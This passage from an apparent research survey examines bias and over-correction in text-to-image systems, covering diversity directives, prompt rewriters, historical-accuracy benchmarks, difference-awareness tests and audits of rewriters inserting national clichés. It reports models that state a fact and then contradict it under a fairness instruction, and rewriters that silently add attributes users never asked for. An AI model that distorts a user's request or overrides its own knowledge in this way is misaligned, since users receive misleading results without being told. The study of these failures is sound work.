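The comparison figures cover different populations; the one for astronauts, for example, counts everyone NASA has ever selected. They also aren't necessarily the right target, since a company may have good reasons to show a higher share of women among pilots than there is. But they show that DALL-E 3 did more than remove the usual surplus of men. For "a scientist", the two Stable Diffusion models drew 0% and 4% women and Emu drew 32%, while DALL-E 3 overshot the real share of women by more than any of these models fell short of it.

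These results are almost the reverse of OpenAI's test in March 2025, in which DALL-E 3 drew mostly men. Both tests used the same image model, so the difference probably lies in the text it received. Hammad and Sowah used the API in 2024 and saw it add genders to prompts, but the rewriter in OpenAI's test may not have had the same instructions. If so, the rewriting layer alone could change the pictures from a large majority of men to a large majority of women.

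*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested explicit diversity instructions written by the user. It compared five image models' pictures of a chief executive, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete with and without those instructions. xAI's Grok-2 drew all ten chief executives and all ten software engineers as men without the instructions and as women with them. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's athletes also went from all men to all women, and its teachers went from all white to all Asian.

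The instructions sometimes reduced the number of women. Google's Imagen 4 drew only female nurses from the neutral prompt and 40% female nurses from the diversity prompt, which is closer to what someone asking for a mix would want. FLUX.1, an open model, drew fewer female chief executives from the diversity prompt than from the neutral one.

Each combination had only ten images, so the uniform results are less certain than they look. A model that drew women 75% of the time would still produce only women in about one of every 18 sets of ten. The study shows that a request for diversity can produce a new majority, but its percentages are too uncertain to rank the models.

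### Historical accuracy in newer models

Image models can misrepresent history even without a diversity instruction. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell to generate pictures of people doing 100 everyday activities in ten periods from the seventeenth century onward. The prompts, such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century", did not specify race or gender. In most periods, the models drew more white people than seemed historically plausible. FLUX.1 drew too many men, even for cooking, but too many women in its pictures of education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

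The standard of plausibility here was GPT-4o's estimate of the likely mix of people for each activity and period. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked such estimates against real statistics for education, agriculture and work, but only by gender and continent, because the data had no racial categories. Their prompts also named no country, although the people listening to music in 1750 were very different in Vienna and Beijing. The results are therefore better evidence of large distortions than of their exact size. The models also got objects wrong. An automated check found anachronisms, such as a laptop in the 1930s, in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures, though the check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time.

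In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) came closer to repeating the DoFaiR experiment. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 subjects whose race and gender are open, such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "samurai". They generated 100 images of each and scored the models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the races or genders a model drew that fit the subject, so a model that draws both East Asian and Western samurai has a racial precision of 50%. Recall is the share of the fitting races or genders that the model drew. A model that draws only Western farmers has perfect racial precision but a recall of 25%, because the benchmark uses four racial groups and all of them include farmers.

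Nearly all the models, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, had high precision. They rarely drew a samurai or a pope as the wrong kind of person, but they drew too narrow a range of farmers. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It had the best recall but more often added people who did not belong. DALL-E 3's high precision suggests that OpenAI's rewriter usually left well-known historical subjects alone, which makes it less likely that the rewriter badly distorted DoFaiR's plain prompts. DoFaiR's groups are more obscure, though, and a rewriter that handles popes correctly may still misrepresent who took part in a nineteenth-century uprising.

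Friedrich and colleagues also tried adding diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5. One method pushed each picture toward a randomly chosen gender and race regardless of the prompt, as a blanket directive would. It had lower precision than methods that first considered which attributes the prompt left open, because it changed the gender and race of popes as readily as those of chief executives. The problem DoFaiR measured in older models therefore persisted in a newer one when the intervention ignored context. However, DivBench is small, and some of its labels are debatable, such as its listing of "Olympic medal winner" as a subject with a fixed race.

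Attempts to reduce bias can introduce historical errors even without adding words to a prompt. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a way to reduce bias in an image model's output without retraining the model. In tests on prompts whose subjects had a historically fixed gender, both this method and another called FairPrompt inaccurately added women.

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof of a trade-off between factuality and fairness. For example, if 30% of scientists are women, a set of pictures cannot both match that figure and show equal numbers of women and men. But this limit applies to each request separately, so a service need not treat "a scientist" and "the delegates of 1787" in the same way. In DivBench, the method that rewrote each prompt according to its context had the highest precision and recall.

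No repeat of DoFaiR on the image models of 2026 appears to have been published, so nobody knows how much a diversity phrase would reduce their accuracy. OpenAI's 2025 check for over-correction used prompts such as "the founding fathers" but did not add a diversity phrase to them. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) used newer systems, including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to test a method for making prompts fairer, and scored how evenly the pictures covered race, gender and age. Such a score rises when women are added to a picture of a historically all-male assembly, even though the picture becomes less accurate.

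*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) does compare pictures with real populations, though only present-day ones. Its prompts hint at race through a surname, a job or a place, and it compares the results with the United States census using total variation distance:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - c_i|$$

$p_i$ is a racial group's share of the people in the pictures, and $c_i$ is its share in the census. Google's Imagen 4 Fast had an average distance of 0.312, which means that about 31% of the people in its pictures would have to belong to a different group to match the census. It drew too many white people in pictures of jobs, and too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. In these tests, Imagen's mistake was the opposite of Gemini's in 2024.

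## Why the model's own knowledge does not prevent the error

Recent language models can readily identify the delegates to the American constitutional convention of 1787 as white men. If a rewriter describes some of them as Black women, the system probably applied a directive even though it contained the knowledge that the directive didn't fit the request.

To test this claim, researchers have to distinguish what the rewriter knows, what the image model has learned, and what determines the picture. They can check the rewriter's knowledge by asking it questions, and the image model's associations by giving it plain prompts that haven't been rewritten. The ImageFX pictures of medieval England were a rough check of Imagen 2's associations. The image model works from the revised prompt, so the rewriter's knowledge affects the picture only if it changes that prompt. The image model's associations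 mostly fill in what the prompt leaves open.

Besides having the historical fact, the rewriter has to identify this request as an exception to the directive because of who attended the convention, and then write the prompt accordingly. If it fails at either step, the user gets the same wrong picture.

### How a directive overrides what the models know

Developers commonly train language models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's message. Otherwise a customer could talk a shop's AI assistant into ignoring the shop's refund policy. In an image service, the system prompt explicitly instructs the rewriter to vary people, but the rewriter has to infer from a request for the Founding Fathers what they should look like. It could satisfy both the directive and the request by assuming that the directive covers only requests that leave people's appearance open, but a blanket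 directive doesn't state that limit.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, a language model identified a group as all male and still planned to change it. Wan and colleagues argue that its reasoning went in the wrong direction because nothing had told it to aim for accuracy. The model probably had many of the relevant facts, since asking it to recall them first restored at least half of the lost accuracy. But the diversity phrase was part of the image request, so the model may have interpreted it as a request for an alternative history, as a human illustrator might have done. The result is therefore weaker evidence about directives in a system prompt, which developers write before they know what the user will ask for.

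The image model usually can't correct the mistake, because the rewriter may have removed the context it needs. Suppose a user asks for the delegates signing the Constitution, and the rewriter describes "a Black woman, a South Asian man and a white man in eighteenth-century coats, signing a document in a panelled hall". The image model may have learned from many paintings that the delegates were white men, but nothing in this description identifies these people as the delegates.

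OpenAI's rule against names could add to the problem. If GPT-4 changed "George Washington" to "an eighteenth-century statesman", DALL-E 3 would lose its best clue to his appearance, and the diversity directive would still require GPT-4 to state a descent for him. This loss is avoidable, since in OpenAI's example GPT-4 removed Nelson Mandela's name but kept his race.

Sometimes the rewriter keeps the words "Founding Fathers" and adds ethnicities that contradict them. The picture then depends on how closely the image model follows the added words. A model that sometimes leaves out details in the prompt, as DALL-E 2 did, will also leave out some mistaken additions. OpenAI found that detailed prompts made DALL-E 3 follow instructions more closely, which reduced some of its biases. Following instructions more closely also makes it more likely to draw an attribute that doesn't belong.

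If a layer adds a wrong attribute to a share $h$ of requests, and the image model draws added attributes with probability $f$, the share of pictures that the layer spoils is

$$E = h \times f$$

If the rewriter keeps making mistakes in 10% of requests, raising $f$ from 60% to 95% increases the share of spoiled pictures from 6% to 9.5%. To get back to 6%, the developer would have to cut those mistakes to about 6.3% of requests.

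In practice, $f$ varies with the words. Qwen-Image followed requests for a stereotypical attribute far more often than requests for its opposite, so an image model's associations with a famous historical group may also make it less likely to follow a wrong addition. This effect should weaken as image models get better at following prompts. Better prompt-following helps when the additions are correct, as it did when Wan and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 facts from Wikipedia.

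### Measuring difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the kind of judgment a rewriter needs, using written questions rather than image requests. They call a model difference-aware if it treats groups differently when the facts or the context call for it. They cite Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as a symptom of the opposite tendency, difference unawareness.

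The test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups alike. Four of the sets are descriptive, meaning they ask about facts. For example, one question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks which item the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

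The other four sets are normative, so their answers depend on values the researchers state. One question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. A matching question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, and the right answer changes from the white American to neither.

The researchers score each set in two ways. Let $A$ be the number of questions where the model correctly picks out a group, and $W$ the number where it picks one although it should have treated both alike. The scores are

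$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

Difference awareness measures how often the model makes a distinction it should make. Context awareness falls when the model makes distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one third on both.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on context awareness. A cautious model that makes 300 correct distinctions and 10 mistaken ones scores 0.30 on difference awareness and 0.97 on context awareness. A model that follows a blanket diversity directive would be close to the cautious extreme, because it would treat groups as interchangeable whatever the request.

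Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Of the 37 earlier benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 favoured models that treat all groups alike, which is a different skill from the one the new tests measure.

This imbalance arises because, as Wang, Phan and colleagues explain in *AI's Fairness Problem*, difference unawareness is easy to measure, whereas measuring difference awareness requires careful thought about context. A tester can swap one group's name for another and check whether the answer changes, without deciding whether it should. Image services are also tempted to test what is easy to measure. In 2023, OpenAI described an evaluation that checked whether its rewriter added race and gender to prompts that needed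 them, and in what proportions. The description does not mention a similar check on prompts that the rewriter should have left alone.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, tended to have better context awareness but not better difference awareness. With only ten models, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Wang and colleagues suspect that difference awareness depends more on how developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

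### What fairness instructions do to correct answers

Wang and colleagues also gave three of the larger models four instructions that earlier researchers had written to reduce bias. One said to choose the most "unbiased and objective" response, and another asked for answers that didn't rely on stereotypes. The longest forbade the model to consider any protected characteristic and warned that "we could be sued". Two of the four were in the system prompt, where an image service would put its directive.

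In nearly every case, the instructions lowered the models' difference awareness. The effect was largest on questions about values, but it also occurred on questions of fact. After an instruction to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were. The exception was the set of questions about asylum, where the instructions may have led models to grant a claim to one group instead of denying it to both.

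These reversals are the best evidence here that a model can answer as if it lacked knowledge it has, because only the instruction changed. Some individual reversals may be due to chance, since the models' word choice was partly random, but chance wouldn't move nearly all the scores in one direction. The wrong answers also weren't always misunderstandings. The longest instruction told the model to answer as if someone had removed all protected characteristics from the question, and a model that obeys it can hardly report that women are overrepresented.

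The study doesn't show that the system prompt's priority caused the reversals, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same instruction in both the system prompt and the user's message. Instructions from a user can have a similar effect. In January 2025, the researchers asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. Gemini correctly identified the emperor as Puyi, then suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed. This is only one example, and the researchers went looking for it, but Gemini stated the relevant fact and ignored it in the same answer.

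Three other instructions tested in the study encouraged models to recognise differences between groups. These raised difference awareness on the value questions but barely changed it on the factual ones. They generally lowered context awareness, because the models began to make distinctions where they shouldn't. A general instruction could make the models distinguish more or less often, but it didn't teach them when to do so. An image service could have the same trouble if it replaced "show a range of people" with "respect historical differences".

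### Whether the model recognises the exception

All these failures may instead occur because the model knows who attended the convention of 1787 but doesn't recognise that this limits an instruction to vary people. In that case, it lacks part of the understanding that the task requires, and saying that it merely fails to use its knowledge would overstate what it understands. Wrong pictures and low scores on difference awareness fit both explanations.

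The remedy depends on whether the rewriter can recognise exceptions when asked. If it can, but doesn't do so while rewriting, making it check for them first should help. If it can't, that extra step would only add another wrong answer, and the developer would have to supply the judgment another way.

An experiment could separate the two by giving the same rewriter the same directive and request in two conversations. In the first, it would rewrite the request under the directive. In the second, it would answer whether the directive fits the request. The table shows how to interpret the results when the directive doesn't fit.

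| Rewriter's answer | It applies the directive | It leaves the directive out |
|---|---|---|
| "The directive doesn't fit" | It can recognise the exception but doesn't act on it | It handles the exception correctly |
| "The directive fits" | It doesn't recognise the exception | It gets the right result without stating the right reason |

If most of the wrong rewrites fell in the top row, the evidence would favour the explanation that the rewriter could judge whether the directive fit but didn't use that judgment. The test would also need requests such as "a firefighter", where the directive does fit, because otherwise a rewriter that always answered "doesn't fit" would seem to recognise every exception. Asking separately who was present would show whether the rewriter knew the facts. Because the question about fit draws attention to the exception, a correct answer would show only that the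 rewriter can recognise the exception when asked, not that it did so while rewriting.

The wording of the question would also need to vary. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave samples of Wang's questions to 13 models in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. For the typical model and question set, format accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness between formats and repeated runs. That share can be high even when format has a small effect, because repeated runs in one format varied little. But the effect was large enough to change the models' ranking, so testing in a single format would be a poor way to decide what a rewriter understands.

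### A version of the test with written questions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on Wang's four sets of value questions in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026). They left out the factual sets because a wrong answer there might just reflect missing knowledge. In their method, the model first labels a case as calling for equal or different treatment, then answers the question with that label in view. They tested it on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

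The two-step method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. The alternatives included a prompt that defined the two principles and another that gave the model a pair of examples from the same set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They also examined the internal activity of seven open models as they answered normally. In six of them, units linked to equal treatment were more active than units linked to different treatment in more than 70% of cases.

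The labels from the first step are less encouraging. Half the cases in each set called for different treatment, so a model that labelled every case correctly would use that label 50% of the time. The table shows how often three of the models used it.

| Question set | GPT-5.6-Luna | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful assumptions | 28.0% | 26.1% | 100% |
| More harmful phrases | 32.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
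| Efforts to increase representation at work | 96.7% | 37.7% | 100% |
| Cultural appropriation | 10.6% | 0.05% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.6-Luna labelled 96.7% of the workplace cases as different, so it must have mislabelled at least 93% of those that called for equal treatment. In the cultural appropriation set, it must have missed at least 79% of the cases that called for different treatment. These figures favour the rival explanation, because the model was often wrong when it had to judge a case directly.

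They also weaken the main result. Llama-3-8B gave nearly every case the same label, so any gain in its difference awareness could come from a standing instruction to differentiate, similar to the instructions that Wang and colleagues found to cause over-correction.

The labels in the prompts may have confused the models. The prompts called equal treatment "Liberty" and different treatment "Difference", after the political philosopher John Rawls, and a plainer question might have produced better answers. A model's answers may also have reflected different values from those behind the questions, for instance on whether employers should make a special effort to recruit underrepresented groups. Unlike those questions, the question of how to depict the delegates of 1787 has a right answer in the historical record.

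Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' labels with correct ones and with deliberately wrong ones. On the sets about representation at work and cultural appropriation, correct labels led to better decisions. On the two sets about harm, the labels made little difference, and one model sometimes did as well or better with the wrong ones. So even a correct judgment about whether groups should be treated differently may not affect the final answer. In an image service, a rewriter might likewise state that a directive doesn't fit and still follow it.

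### Whether a stronger rewriter would solve the problem

Better models help with part of the task, since a rewriter needs to know who belonged to a historical group and stronger models generally know more history. Context awareness also rises with capability, which is encouraging. GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's 2025 check for over-correction, although OpenAI had changed much besides the rewriter.

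GPT-5.5's scores are more mixed. Tang and colleagues report its lowest and highest average score across the 22 formats.

| Question set | Difference awareness | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Religions by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.22–0.37 |
| Groups in occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| American law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Claims to asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.54–0.78 |
| More harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 |
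| More harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Efforts to increase representation at work | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 |

GPT-5.5 made both kinds of mistake. On harmful assumptions, it missed most of the distinctions it should have made but rarely made one it shouldn't. On groups in occupations, it found most of the real differences but also reported many that didn't exist. Its poor results on religion may reflect missing knowledge, since those questions require comparisons such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010. A rewriter with this pattern could apply a diversity directive too widely for some subjects and too narrowly for others.

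A stronger model may also follow a bad directive more closely. Wang and colleagues tested fairness instructions on larger models because earlier work had found that larger models respond to them more, and the instructions still made the answers worse. A more capable rewriter could therefore be better at recognizing exceptions but also more likely to follow a directive that allows none. Their experiments don't settle which effect would be larger in an image service.

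The results for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's 2023 comparison suggest that training for the particular task may matter more than a model's general ability. This is good news for image services, which have reason to use a small rewriter because it is cheaper and faster than much stronger models.

Some requests would be difficult even for a rewriter with all the relevant historical knowledge. The musical *Hamilton* casts mostly actors of colour as the American founders. If a user asks for a poster for a school play about the Founding Fathers, a varied cast may be right, even though the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention were all white men. The rewriter has to infer what the user wants, often from a single sentence.

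## Stereotypes that rewriting adds without being asked

The rewriter for Google's Imagen 4 fills in what people look like, as the GPT-4 rewriter did when it turned "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with white hair. Given the prompt "a couple", it described a man with short dark hair embracing a woman in a white sundress on a beach at sunset. Details like these leave the image model much less to vary from one attempt to the next.

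Urman and colleagues audited three commercial rewriters and picked several examples at random. In one, DALL-E 3's rewriter received "an opposition politician in Australia". It put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground, and it dropped the word "opposition".

### An audit of three rewriters

The audit uses WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts. Urman and colleagues began with 280 everyday requests in English, such as "a living room", spread evenly over 14 subjects that include housing, politics and policing. They made a version of each request for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, covering 15 languages. For example, they wrote "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations.

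The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised prompts. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about mainland China but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries, so its results for China leave out most of the political prompts.

Of the three rewriters, at least DALL-E 3's was doing more than adding detail, because OpenAI had given it a diversity directive. The researchers could not see Google's instructions for Imagen 4's rewriter. They did not ask GPT-5.4-nano, the rewriter for GPT-Image-1.5, to add anything, though OpenAI may have given it other instructions. But no request in the set and no publicly known instruction asked for national symbols.

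To measure how much the name of a place changes a revised prompt, Urman and colleagues calculate a markedness score. The term comes from linguistics, where the unmarked form is the default that speakers leave unqualified, like "nurse" beside "male nurse". A small language model turns each revised prompt into an embedding. The score compares the embedding for the plain request with the one for the same request in a named place:

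$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{plain}},\, e_{\text{place}})$$

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts diverge in meaning. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the plain living room has the embedding (1, 0), the American one (0.8, 0.6) and the Finnish one (0.6, 0.8), their cosines with the plain room are 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives the American room a score of 0.2 and the Finnish room 0.4. The researchers averaged these scores over all the requests for each place.

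The United States had the lowest average with every rewriter, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest average, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The length of the revised prompts explained almost none of the differences.

A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio, and a user who names a country probably wants the picture to reflect it. *CulturalFrames* (2025) therefore tests image models on what a prompt's cultural setting implies as well as on what the prompt states. The order of the places is more telling than the scores, because it suggests that the rewriters treat a request with no country as roughly American.

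The plain prompts were all in English, so the American and British prompts may have scored low partly because they were in English too. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany came third with prompts in German, ahead of Australia and India with prompts in English.

### Snow and chalets, whatever the topic

Markedness measures how far a revised prompt moved from the default, but not whether the rewriter added something suitable. A rewriter could score high by giving each Finnish scene its own well-chosen details or by adding snow to all of them. Urman and colleagues designed a second measure, the flattening score, to distinguish these two cases.

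They first listed the words that the rewriter had inserted for each place, leaving out place names. They then identified the distinctive ones, which the rewriter inserted often for that place and seldom for others. Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that passes a threshold for distinctiveness. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The flattening score is their average:

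$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Suppose a rewriter inserts 1,000 different words into the 280 prompts about one country, and 180 of those words are distinctive. Prevalence is then 0.18. If at least one of the top ten appears in 240 prompts, spread is about 0.86 and the flattening score is about 0.52. For a second country, 250 of 1,000 inserted words might be distinctive, but at least one of the top ten might appear in only 112 prompts, where they suit the topic. Prevalence is then 0.25, spread is 0.40, and the flattening score is lower, at about 0.33.

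Finland and Switzerland resemble the first country. Finland scored 0.55 with GPT-Image-1.5 when the prompts were in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages with every rewriter. In such places, only 15% to 22% of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The rewriters added "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" to nearly any scene. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

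The researchers write that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalise places with only one of the two. An ordinary average does the opposite, because very high spread can make up for low prevalence, as it did for Finland and Switzerland. In practice the score depends mainly on spread, so it is best read as a measure of how often a rewriter uses the same few words, which is still the behaviour in question.

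The table gives the four most distinctive words for each of six places. The software split some phrases into single words, so "decker" comes from "double-decker" and "jack" from "Union Jack".

| Place | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, in Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | nordic, snowy, winter, snow | pine, nordic, snow, birch |
| Switzerland, in German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, alpine, mountain, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine |
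| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas |
| China | han, uighur, hui, zhuang | neon, lion, skyscraper, information | dragon, skyscraper, noodle, bamboo |
| Britain | decker, double, jack, telephone | jack, union, decker, double | decker, victorian, jack, telephone |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

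Most of these words would be harmless in a single picture, since Finland has snow and some Swiss people live in chalets. But Finland also has summers and office blocks, so repeating the same details across a set of pictures gives a distorted view of the country, just as repeatedly showing surgeons as men gives a distorted view of the profession.

The row for China is unusual because the four most distinctive words in DALL-E 3's prompts are the names of ethnic groups, and "Manchu" and "Tibetan" are also in the top ten. DALL-E 3's lists for Cameroon include "Fulani" and "Bantu", and its list for Taiwan includes "Hakka". The other two rewriters' top tens for these places contain no such names. The likely cause is OpenAI's diversity directive, which required DALL-E 3's rewriter to state each person's descent. In Chinese scenes, the rewriter seems to have met that requirement by assigning people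 to Chinese ethnic groups. A diversity directive can therefore adapt to the setting, but a group picture of one Han, one Uighur, one Hui and one Zhuang person would be as unrepresentative of most Chinese towns as the families described earlier were of most families.

### Adding "traditional" to a request

Some of these additions affect the clothes people are shown wearing. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people from 206 countries doing five ordinary things: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a café, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Each model produced one picture for each country and activity, for a total of 2,060 across both models. Alsudais labelled them by hand.

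People wore traditional clothing in 28.4% of the pictures. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In the soccer and jogging scenes, 15.9% of the pictures showed someone in clothes impractical for the sport.

The revised prompts that OpenAI's API returned for DALL-E 3's pictures often contained the word "traditional", which no original prompt had used. For a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal at home, the rewriter specified "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and a traditional Saudi dish. The word appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures with traditional clothing, compared with 16.6% of those for other pictures.

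That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word "traditional" was much more common in prompts about some activities than others. It appeared in 88.5% of the revised prompts about cooking, 31.5% of those about coffee, 10.1% about jogging, 4.3% about soccer and 1.0% about working. The images of cooking and coffee also had the most traditional clothing. Pooling the five activities would therefore create a gap even if the word made no difference within any of them. In the cooking prompts, "traditional" may also have described only the food.

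The soccer pictures suggest that the word "traditional" was not the only cause. Nearly a quarter of them, counting both models, showed players or spectators in traditional clothing, although DALL-E 3's rewriter had hardly ever used the word. The rewriter could express the idea in other ways. One revised prompt asked for people in suitable sports clothes "while also reflecting their cultural context", and the picture showed both traditional and impractical clothing. But the image model may also have associated some nationalities with robes and headscarves even without such instructions. Gemini produced similar pictures, but Alsudais could not obtain its revised prompts.

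### Drawing each request with and without the revision

To separate the rewriter's contribution from the image model's, Urman and colleagues generated images from both the original prompts and GPT-5.4-nano's rewrites. They used two open image models that do not rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all the settings the same. Since the same model produced both images in each pair, its own associations could not explain a consistent difference between them.

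The test covered prompts in English about Australia, India, Britain and the United States. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers calculated the flattening score from the words in its descriptions.

| Place | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt | FLUX.2, original prompt | FLUX.2, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
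| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
| Britain | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Flattening rose in all eight comparisons. Some scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers apparently added prevalence and spread here without halving the total. These scores can be compared with each other but not with the earlier scores for Finland and Switzerland.

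Britain accounts for about half of the rise in the average with SDXL and four-fifths with FLUX.2. Without Britain, FLUX.2's average would have risen only from about 0.85 to 0.88. The researchers did not test flattening for significance because there were so few places.

They did test markedness, which they could compare request by request. It rose significantly for all four places with FLUX.2 and for every place except India with SDXL. SDXL's pictures of India were already far from the default, and their median markedness rose only from 0.775 to 0.780.

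The revised prompts added national clichés to FLUX.2's pictures. The word "union", from the British flag, appeared in the descriptions of 11.7% of the pictures of Britain made from the original prompts and 40.1% of those made from the revised ones. Rain went from none of the British pictures to 8.8%, and deserts from none of the Australian ones to 14.3%. Pictures of the United States, the country closest to the default, also gained some clichés, with "suburban" rising from 1.8% to 12.9%.

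Other changes had little to do with national stereotypes. Sunsets became more common in SDXL's pictures of both Australia and the United States, probably because rewriters tend to add attractive light. The revised prompts also eliminated one unflattering detail from SDXL's pictures of India, the unpaved ground that had appeared in 6.7% of them.

The examples from India also show that the rewriter isn't the only source of stereotypes. FLUX.2 drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, so it had already learned those associations. The revised prompts added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. In the commercial systems, only a third to just under half of the words that distinguished one place's pictures also distinguished its revised prompts. The image model may have supplied much of the rest.

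The paired design is good evidence that GPT-5.4-nano's revisions caused the difference in these pictures, but it cannot show that a rewriter has to cause it. The revised prompts were much longer and more specific than the originals, and a person expanding "a street in the UK" into a paragraph might add a red bus too. A third set of prompts, equally detailed but written to avoid clichés, would have been a useful comparison. The test also covered only one small rewriter and four English-speaking countries, while the most heavily flattened places were elsewhere.

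Urman and colleagues tried to fill the last gap with a case study of Switzerland. They generated images for the same 280 requests using three sets of prompts: prompts in German, French or Italian, English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", and GPT-5.4-nano's revisions of the English prompts. Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of language, and comparing the last two shows the effect of revision.

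The revisions introduced lederhosen and fondue, while the change of language mostly affected generic things such as billboards and stovetops. The researchers report a median distance of 0.78 with SDXL and 0.69 with FLUX.2 for the revision step, and slightly more for language and revision combined. These figures are hard to interpret because unrevised pictures in the main test had already scored between 0.53 and 0.78. The words added by the revisions are clearer evidence that the effect extends to Switzerland. For some pictures from German, French and Italian prompts, the image model may have processed the text incorrectly, which would exaggerate the effect of language.

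### When a language model reads the prompt

Commercial rewriters' instructions are mostly hidden, so it is hard to know which additions a developer intended. Open models avoid this problem because their instructions are public. Qwen-Image's default system prompt calls for the "color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and spatial relationships" of objects and background. FLUX.2's directs the language model to focus on objects, their attributes and their actions. Neither mentions gender, age or ethnicity. SANA1.5's doesn't call for them either, but one of its worked examples rewrites a busy street as a scene with "a diverse crowd".

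Park and colleagues investigated whether such instructions still affect who appears in the picture. Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 1,024 prompts built from 256 occupations, each at four levels of detail:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | "A botanist" |
| One demographic attribute | "Young botanist" |
| An attribute and an activity | "A young botanist is talking with friends" |
| Expanded | A long description that a language model wrote from the occupation |

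The expanded prompts themselves include personal characteristics that the original requests did not specify. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model that wrote them, turned "a home health aide" into a professional woman in her late 40s, "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard, and "a credit analyst" into a young woman in a black suit. It did not always do this. Its description of an accountant, for example, does not specify the person's sex.

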